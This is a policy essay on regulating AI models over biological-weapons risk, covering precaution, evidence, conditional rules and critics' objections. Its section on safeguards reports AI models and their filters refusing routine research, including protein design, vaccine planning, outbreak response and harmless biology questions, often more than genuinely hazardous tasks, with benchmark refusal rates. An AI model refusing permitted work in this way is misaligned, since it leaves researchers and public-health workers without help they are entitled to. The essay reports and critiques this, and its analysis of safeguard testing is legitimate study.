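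Sunstein thinks the strong version fails as a matter of logic, because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health. A ban on discussing virology with chatbots would hinder some attackers, but it would also slow some vaccine research. Slower vaccine research threatens health, so the strong principle forbids the ban too. In a similar remark quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein wrote that forbidding any action with a 1 per cent chance of significant harm would probably result in paralysis.

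Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle workable because they see only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature too much, fear what comes easily to mind, neglect probabilities and overlook the wider effects of regulation. For example, an engineered plague is easy to imagine because it is a familiar film plot, but hardly anyone pictures a drug that was never developed. These biases are a good reason to distrust one's first reaction, but they are not evidence of how large either risk is.

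Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and he compares such regulation to buying insurance. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends precautions against worst cases on three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off measures whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call uncertainty to distinguish it from measurable risk.

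Under real uncertainty, one possible rule is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. The rule gives a clear answer if a precaution costs little. But if governments crippled biological research to prevent an attack, the worst outcome might be a natural pandemic without a vaccine, and the rule would no longer favour precaution. The blogger at The Volokh Conspiracy complained that Sunstein seemed to introduce some of his narrower principles ad hoc. The complaint has some merit, but his principle for catastrophic risks at least makes people consider the worst case on both sides.

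### What counts as evidence

The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, synthesises the science on general-purpose AI (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It describes an "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, the technology advances rapidly while evidence about new risks and remedies emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may be harmed first. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

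Waiting is less informative than it sounds. Suppose that the true annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic is either 0.3 or 1.5 per cent, and that an official thinks the two equally likely. Five years then pass without an epidemic:

chance of five quiet years at 0.3 per cent = 0.997^5 = 98.5 per cent

chance of five quiet years at 1.5 per cent = 0.985^5 = 92.7 per cent

probability that the higher risk is correct = 92.7 / (92.7 + 98.5) = 48.5 per cent

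The official began at 50 per cent and has learned almost nothing from the absence of attacks. It would take about 200 years without an attack to make an annual risk of 1.5 per cent implausible at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so anyone who wants to know sooner needs evidence other than the record of attacks.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes roughly this view. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to advise the state, and the group published the report in June 2025. The report argues that evidence-based policy should draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

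The nuclear comparison shows that reliable prediction is possible, but it makes predictions about AI seem more reliable than they are. Physicists can calculate the effect of a bomb, but biologists still disagree about how much a chatbot helps a beginner. Peppin and colleagues judged that the early studies were often speculative and limited in method.

The group's historical cases are more useful. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had evidence that their products were harmful, which the public lacked, and the group concludes that governments should make AI companies disclose what they know. Such cases involve some hindsight, since people remember the warnings that came true, but the lesson about disclosure applies however dangerous the product turns out to be.

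The group also revised its March 2025 draft before publishing the final version in June, noting growing evidence, including developers' own findings, that models could contribute to CBRN risks. It recommended publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers, using outside evaluators and collecting incident reports. SB 53 followed much of this advice. These measures partly avoid the evidence dilemma because they produce the evidence that stricter rules would need, and they remain useful if the danger turns out to be small.

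### Rules that wait for a trigger

Rules made early can still fit the technology badly. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The underlying problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, is that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but nobody knows then what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, it is hard to control because people depend on it.

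A conditional rule is the best reply. Lawmakers decide in advance what must happen if a model crosses a capability threshold, and the expensive duties apply only from then on. AAP mentions such "if-then" commitments among the approaches in the International AI Safety Report. Suppose that testing costs the industry $20 million a year, strong safeguards cost $1 billion, and there is a 30 per cent chance that models will cross the threshold:

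safeguards for everyone from the start = $1 billion a year

test first, add safeguards if needed = $20 million + (0.3 × $1 billion) = $320 million a year

People can accept this bargain even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks models will never be much help to a weapon-maker expects it to cost little more than $20 million.

The bargain fails if evaluators miss a dangerous ability, because the safeguards then never take effect. With an open-weight model, adding them later would be too late. The threshold therefore needs a safety margin, even though this will produce some false alarms. Anthropic has already placed Mythos 5 above its CB-1 threshold, so the condition is no longer entirely hypothetical. For the most capable models, the question is now partly whether existing safeguards are good enough, rather than whether to prepare them.

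### Rules that change or expire

Biology has an encouraging precedent for precautionary rules that were later loosened. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt. They met at Asilomar in California the following year, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for the research it funded. The agency began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, as experiments showed that the work was safer than many had feared. By the early 1980s most such experiments needed little special approval.

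It worked partly because scientists ran experiments on the risk while the restrictions were in force. They also had few commercial rivals at first, unlike AI developers. A review of AI rules would similarly need new laboratory trials and reports of near misses. If reviewers looked only at whether an attack had occurred, five years without one wouldn't show whether the rule had worked or had never been necessary.

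Some legislators prefer to give a law an expiry date, which forces its supporters to make their case again. An expiry date does not always produce a serious reassessment. Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent early in 2006. Rules can also lapse while the danger remains, as the American programme for protecting high-risk chemical sites did in 2023 because Congress did not renew it.

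The choice between compulsory review and an expiry date should depend on what happens if the legislature does nothing. Compulsory review is better for testing and incident reports, because they impose little burden and a gap in them would destroy the record that later decisions need. An expiry date is better for a burdensome restriction with uncertain benefits, such as a ban on publishing a certain class of biological model. Its supporters would then have to present evidence that the restriction still justified the burden on researchers.

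## Objections that the rules are overcautious

A critic can accept that governments should sometimes act before an attack and still think that these particular fears are exaggerated, or that the remedies do more harm than good. Most such critics make factual claims about why weapons programmes fail, how much chatbots help an attacker and what burdens safeguards impose. If true, a few of these claims would weaken the case for any regulation of AI models in this field, but most are objections only to badly designed rules.

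### Attackers lack skill and materials, not information

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has set out the fullest version of this objection. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that people have been predicting since the 1980s that some new technology would let amateurs make biological weapons. They made this prediction about DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR before AI. In her view, past weapons programmes struggled for other reasons.

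Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make the weapon from the documents. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the site then took three more years of experiments. The factory took five years to achieve production, and the finished weapon differed from the original design.

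Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as laboratory tips that a chatbot could write down. Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A secret programme usually starts with little of this knowledge, and its secrecy makes learning harder. Olvera likewise argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire laboratory skills from hands-on mentors.

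The usual reply is that chatbots can now troubleshoot. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a user without training can't tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions don't give the user the skill to follow them. The Massachusetts laboratory trial supports her first point, though better models should give bad advice less often.

A better reply is that automation could reduce the need for hands-on skill. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 directed six rounds of experiments on making proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of production by 40 per cent, while people only prepared ingredients and handled supplies. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could erode the tacit-knowledge barrier as biotechnology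 becomes more automated and standardised. Richard Moulange went further, arguing in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the barrier is ending.

That seems premature. The GPT-5 experiment began with a clear numerical target and a working robotic laboratory, and a weapons project would have neither at the start. The working viruses designed with Evo 2 also impressed Moulange, but they came from an expert laboratory, so they are weak evidence of what beginners could do.

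An attacker without a robotic laboratory could try to hire one, or pay a contract laboratory to do separate pieces of the work. Outsourcing would replace some of the manual skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, but it would also give the laboratory's owner a chance to ask who the customer is and what the work is for, as a DNA supplier does. None of the four AI laws covers these laboratories, which looks like an oversight if skill is the main barrier.

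The Soviet cases are also an imperfect guide to terrorism. Stepnogorsk was built for industrial production, and a small group would need far less than it could produce. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, one experienced scientist carried out the attack alone. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that chatbots will soon let anyone make a biological weapon, but much weaker for people who already have most of the skills.

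Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to help more countries enforce export controls, which force a covert programme to work with ill-matched equipment, and to add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. She wants researchers to observe what scientists can and cannot do with AI in real laboratories before governments regulate it. A law that requires realistic testing would produce some of that evidence, but all her objections would apply to a law that treated a high score on a written test as proof of danger.

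### The information is already public

In April 2026, scientists described conversations in which chatbots had discussed biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, had already concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they added nothing to what was on the internet.

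The objection is largely right about facts. A person can learn from a library book which diseases governments once tried to turn into weapons, and a chatbot only saves them a few hours.

Guidance through a task can go beyond public information, because a diagnosis of one person's failed experiment is unlikely to be in print anywhere. SFist reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who has spent years testing these systems, told The New York Times that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning in their answers. Every fact in such an answer may be public even though nobody has published the combination.

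Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, offered a more careful defence in Ynet News' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, distinguishing plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act. The distinction is fair, and readers can't tell from an alarming transcript which of the two a chatbot gave. But two months after the companies' statements, Anthropic classed Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Mythos 5 was a newer model, so the company did not contradict itself, but "it's all public" has become a poor general description of what the best models provide.

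The comparison with the internet also leaves out people who would never have tried. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt something dangerous and 1 per cent succeed. If chatbots leave the success rate unchanged but make the project look manageable to 200 more:

successes before = 100 × 0.01 = 1

successes after = 300 × 0.01 = 3

An uplift trial cannot measure whether chatbots change the number of people who attempt misuse, because its organisers tell every participant to attempt the task. Nobody knows whether chatbots encourage more attempts or discourage them by refusing and reporting users. A finding of no uplift per person therefore does not quite show that chatbots add no risk.

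The objection justifies an exception for public information, like the one in the American state laws, but not an exemption from testing. Only a comparison with existing sources can show how much a model adds to them.

### The early studies were weak

Much of the alarm about chatbots began with a 2023 study in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They did not test what similar students could find with a search engine.

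*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Peppin, Reuel and colleagues first posted in December 2024, is the best-known critique of this research. They found four studies of chatbots to examine. Two were the RAND and OpenAI comparisons, neither of which found a statistically significant difference. In a third, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues concluded that popular concern went beyond the scientific evidence.

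Peppin and colleagues were right about the research available to them, but their conclusion was somewhat stronger than it could support, because small studies can easily miss a real difference. They asked for rigour from people who claimed a danger, but treated inconclusive results as reassuring. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop models, though most came from universities and research institutes.

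Later studies have addressed some of the criticisms, including the claim that nobody had measured significant uplift. Zhang and colleagues found significant uplift on written biology tasks, although Hong and colleagues found no significant overall gain in the laboratory.

The deeper criticism still stands, because Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole chain from idea to release and show how informational help changes the chance of completing it, and no public study has done this. A complete test would be dangerous and illegal, so researchers will always have to infer the risk from harmless parts of the work.

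Peppin and colleagues also wrote that dismissing the potential danger would be irresponsible and that their conclusions did not extend to future models. Anyone who cites the review as evidence that the models of 2026 are harmless is misusing it.

Better evidence is affordable. METR suggests that AI companies could pool contributions for laboratory trials, or that government institutes could run them. The Massachusetts trial cost $1.9 million, while New York's original law was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train:

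$1.9 million / $100 million = 1.9 per cent

Weak studies are a good reason not to write any one finding into a statute, and a reason to make developers who can afford to build such models help pay for stronger studies.

### Safeguards get in the way of science

For a long time, the evidence for this complaint was anecdotal. In July 2026, users of Anthropic's Fable 5 posted screenshots in which it declined to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or to list open questions about cancer, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). People post the silliest refusals, so the screenshots can't show how common such refusals were. But Anthropic said in a notice in the product that the safeguards were "intentionally broad" and that this let it offer more advanced abilities sooner.

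More serious accounts concern outbreak response and vaccine research. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who needed information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a researcher in Nigeria describes running into safeguards while using chatbots to plan a Lassa fever vaccine, work the Nigerian government had asked scientists to do.

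Two benchmarks from 2026 now give the complaint some numbers. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three questions about protein design. Within a set, the task stays the same but the protein changes, from a harmless human one to one from a serious pathogen and then to one from a tightly controlled organism or a toxin. They put the questions to 19 models in May 2026. A model that judges risk well should rarely refuse the first kind and refuse more often as the danger rises. The difference between the refusal rates for controlled and harmless proteins is a rough measure of that judgement:

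| Model | Refused, harmless protein | Refused, controlled protein | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every question about controlled proteins. Its successor could not do better, but it refused more than twice as many harmless questions. Most of the other models refused fewer than 7 per cent of the harmless questions. The successor's stricter safeguard brought no benefit on this benchmark's questions, though it may have stopped attacks that the benchmark does not test.

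Protein design is an especially sensitive area of biology, and a student with homework questions would meet far fewer refusals. But even for controlled proteins, a high refusal rate isn't clearly right, because the questions still describe legitimate research, and researchers have to design treatments against toxins. These rates are also far higher than the 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused in the company's own test.

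*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents instead of single answers. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research, such as designing molecules that might become an antivenom, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which is worse than refusing at random, since a random filter would refuse both at the same rate.

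Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters, before the model started work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react more to alarming vocabulary than to the biology. They found early signs that a model can spot more of the real hazards when it is allowed to reason, but the filters stopped so many runs that few were left to analyse.

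A refusal also does more damage in an agent's work than in a conversation, because it can end the whole project. If an agent needs 20 steps and has a 5 per cent chance of a refusal at each:

chance of finishing = 0.95^20 = 36 per cent

This assumes that refusals occur independently of one another. They probably cluster in certain projects, so some scientists would hardly notice them and others could not use the agent at all.

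The companies acknowledge the problem. Sanderford said that Anthropic accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", and OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to block large numbers of biology questions because drug developers and public-health workers rely on the answers. Vetted access should help. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts requests into those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer. But developers have published very little about how many researchers apply for vetted access, how many get it and how long they wait, so it is unclear whether it has reduced the burden on researchers or just replaced refusals with applications.

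None of the four AI laws orders a company to refuse a particular question. Companies choose what their models refuse, so repealing the laws would not necessarily reduce refusals. Legislation may still encourage caution, because a company faces penalties and bad publicity if its model helps an attacker but nothing comparable if its model delays a vaccine. This is the best-documented objection, and it is a strong argument against broad filters but a weak one against asking companies to test their models.

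### Big companies, open models and China

Compliance costs weigh more on small companies because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose that a risk framework, tests and outside reviewers cost $5 million a year:

company with revenue of $50 million: 5 / 50 = 10 per cent

company with revenue of $20 billion: 5 / 20,000 = 0.025 per cent

A large company might welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In a related argument, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned in 2024 that SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed, would harm universities, small companies and open-source developers, partly because it required developers to be able to shut their models down.

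Legislators responded to much of this criticism. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It largely follows the advice of a group that Li helped lead. The objection has more force in Europe than in California because the AI Act has no such revenue test for systemic risk, though its recitals call for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

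One worry is that scientists will leave regulated products for unregulated open-weight models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in September, in which two researchers asked several models how a standard method removes human cells from patients' samples so that doctors can find the infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and an expert gave its answer 75 per cent. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85 per cent. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's.

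A test with one question and one judge is not enough to rank these models. But strict filters do give users a reason to switch to less restricted models, which undermines safety as well as business. When a biologist gives up on Claude and downloads an open Chinese model, Anthropic loses a customer and nobody monitors the conversation. An attacker can make the same switch, so strict filters on closed models protect against misuse only to the extent that those models are more useful for harm than the open ones.

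One Chinese model, however, Kimi K2.6, refused more harmless questions than any other model that Weidener and colleagues tested. They found no significant difference between American and Asian models, though they tested too few of either to detect a moderate one. Refusals differed much more between companies than between the two regions. On this evidence, a company's policy predicts its models' refusals better than its country does.

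Nobody appears to have measured how much business American or European developers have lost because of the present rules. The state laws mainly require companies to publish documents, report incidents and follow their own policies, and no official has to approve a release. These requirements alone seem unlikely to decide a race with China. A licensing system with long delays might, and if one country banned open weights, developers elsewhere would take much of the market for open-weight models. Legislators who want either measure would need to show that other countries will join them, or that the danger is great enough to justify the loss.

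### Spend the money on vaccines, detection and laboratory safety

Vaccines and early detection help against an outbreak whatever its source, even if every filter has failed. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) argues on these grounds that governments should stop relying on containment and invest in the ability to design, test and manufacture treatments very quickly.

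Some safety proposals would use software to predict whether a newly designed protein binds to human cells. Feldman and Feldman tested three leading programs on 13 well-known pairs of viral proteins and human receptors, and the programs missed four, five and six of them. All three also failed to detect binding in any of four altered versions of a protein from the Covid-19 virus, although laboratory work had shown that these still bound.

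Feldman and Feldman's result is a good reason not to rely on binding predictions to regulate biological models. It has little bearing on chatbot filters, which check users' requests, or on DNA screening, which compares orders with known sequences. Feldman and Feldman themselves call sequence comparison effective for known pathogens.

Edward You, who worked on the 2010 DNA screening guidance for the FBI, wants AI's use in defence to get at least as much attention as its dangers. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the officials who drafted the guidance asked what people were ordering and with what intent. They made good progress on the first question and much less on the second. He now wishes they had invited people who understand logistics and customer-supplier relationships. His criticism suggests improving screening as much as reducing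 it.

A different proposal concerns accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which the research organisation published in August 2026, argues that AI will increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. Some of them will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories with harmless aims and no safety staff. Sudarshan and Hersman, who wrote it, recommend:

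- a biosafety certificate as a condition of access to the riskiest models;
- a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI;
- attention to biosafety from insurers, investors and grant-makers; and
- containment standards for automated laboratories, with rules on when an experiment must stop.

Biosafety measures would be useful even if the fear of terrorism proved exaggerated, because laboratory accidents are frequent, whereas an AI-enabled attack has not yet happened. But Sudarshan and Hersman call biosafety a foundation and "not a substitute" for measures against deliberate misuse. Their first recommendation would not work for models with openly released weights, because it depends on controlled access.

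Speed limits what vaccines can do alone. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to have one ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, which is much faster than anyone managed for Covid-19. If infections doubled every week in the meantime:

growth in 100 days = 2^(100/7) = about 20,000 times

Distancing and treatment would slow an outbreak, and early detection would let the response begin sooner, but preventing the outbreak would still be very valuable. Vaccines also don't help against a nerve agent that acts in minutes.

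AI rules and resilience only partly compete for resources. Developers pay for testing their models, while taxpayers fund most vaccine stockpiles and disease surveillance, so cancelling the tests would not automatically free money for resilience. SFist notes that the Trump administration has cut some biodefence funding while reducing oversight. The objection is strong when both jobs would draw on the same public money or the same few virologists. A government would have its priorities wrong if it hired its best specialists to read company risk reports and left nobody to watch for outbreaks.

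### What each objection would have to prove

The critics' evidence is too weak to rule out every regulation of AI models in this field, but each objection counts against some particular kind of rule.

| Objection | Would defeat any AI rule only if | Counts now against |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and materials are the barrier | Neither better models nor hired laboratories could ever replace training | Treating written test scores as proof of danger |
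| The information is public | Personal guidance added nothing to published facts | Counting every clear answer on a sensitive subject as harm |
| The studies are weak | Good studies of current models also found no effect | Permanent bans based on one early finding |
| Safeguards burden science | Even narrow safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent | Broad filters without vetted access |
| Rules help large firms and China | Testing and publication alone drove developers away | Slow licensing, or a ban on open weights in one country |
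| Resilience is a better investment | Countermeasures could contain any outbreak and chemical attacks too | Taking money or virologists from disease surveillance |

### Critics who find the rules too weak

Other specialists worry that the same laws will let dangerous models through. Their first complaint is that developers assess their own work. The European Commission's Code requires "sufficiently robust" safeguards, but GovAI researchers noted in June 2026 that there was no agreed way to evaluate safeguards against biological misuse. Two companies can therefore both claim to meet the standard without having run comparable tests. In October, GovAI recommended ways to strengthen how developers assess and report biological risk under the AI Act.

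Open-weight models are the second gap. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further requests that any responsible model should refuse, and put each to every model five times. Three models refused only one of the 75 attempts:

1 / 75 = 1.3 per cent

All three are open-weight models, so any refusal behaviour would have been easy to remove, but their developers had barely built any in. The benchmark measures whether models answer harmful requests, not how capable they are, so it doesn't show that the answers would have been useful. It does show that careful companies' voluntary safeguards achieve little across the market as a whole.

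The third complaint concerns biological models, on which the two camps partly agree. Peppin and colleagues, who thought fears about chatbots were exaggerated, recommended focusing on models built for biology. They also warned that compute thresholds work badly for these models, which need far less computing than chatbots, and that developers could avoid a definition based on the share of biological data in training by changing that share. Qureshi and colleagues, who consider ESM3 a systemic risk, object to compute thresholds for much the same reason.

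The same safeguard can be both too lax and too strict, so critics on both sides can be right. The strictest system that Wintermute and colleagues tested still let more than a third of the concealed hazards through, and some systems blocked most of the routine research. A law that simply demanded more refusals would block more routine research without necessarily stopping more concealed hazards. Closing the other gaps would also create burdens, since stricter duties on open-weight and biological models would fall largely on the universities and small developers that critics of overcautious rules want to protect. The least burdensome improvement is probably a shared, confidential test of safeguards, which an outside body could run on both closed and open models.
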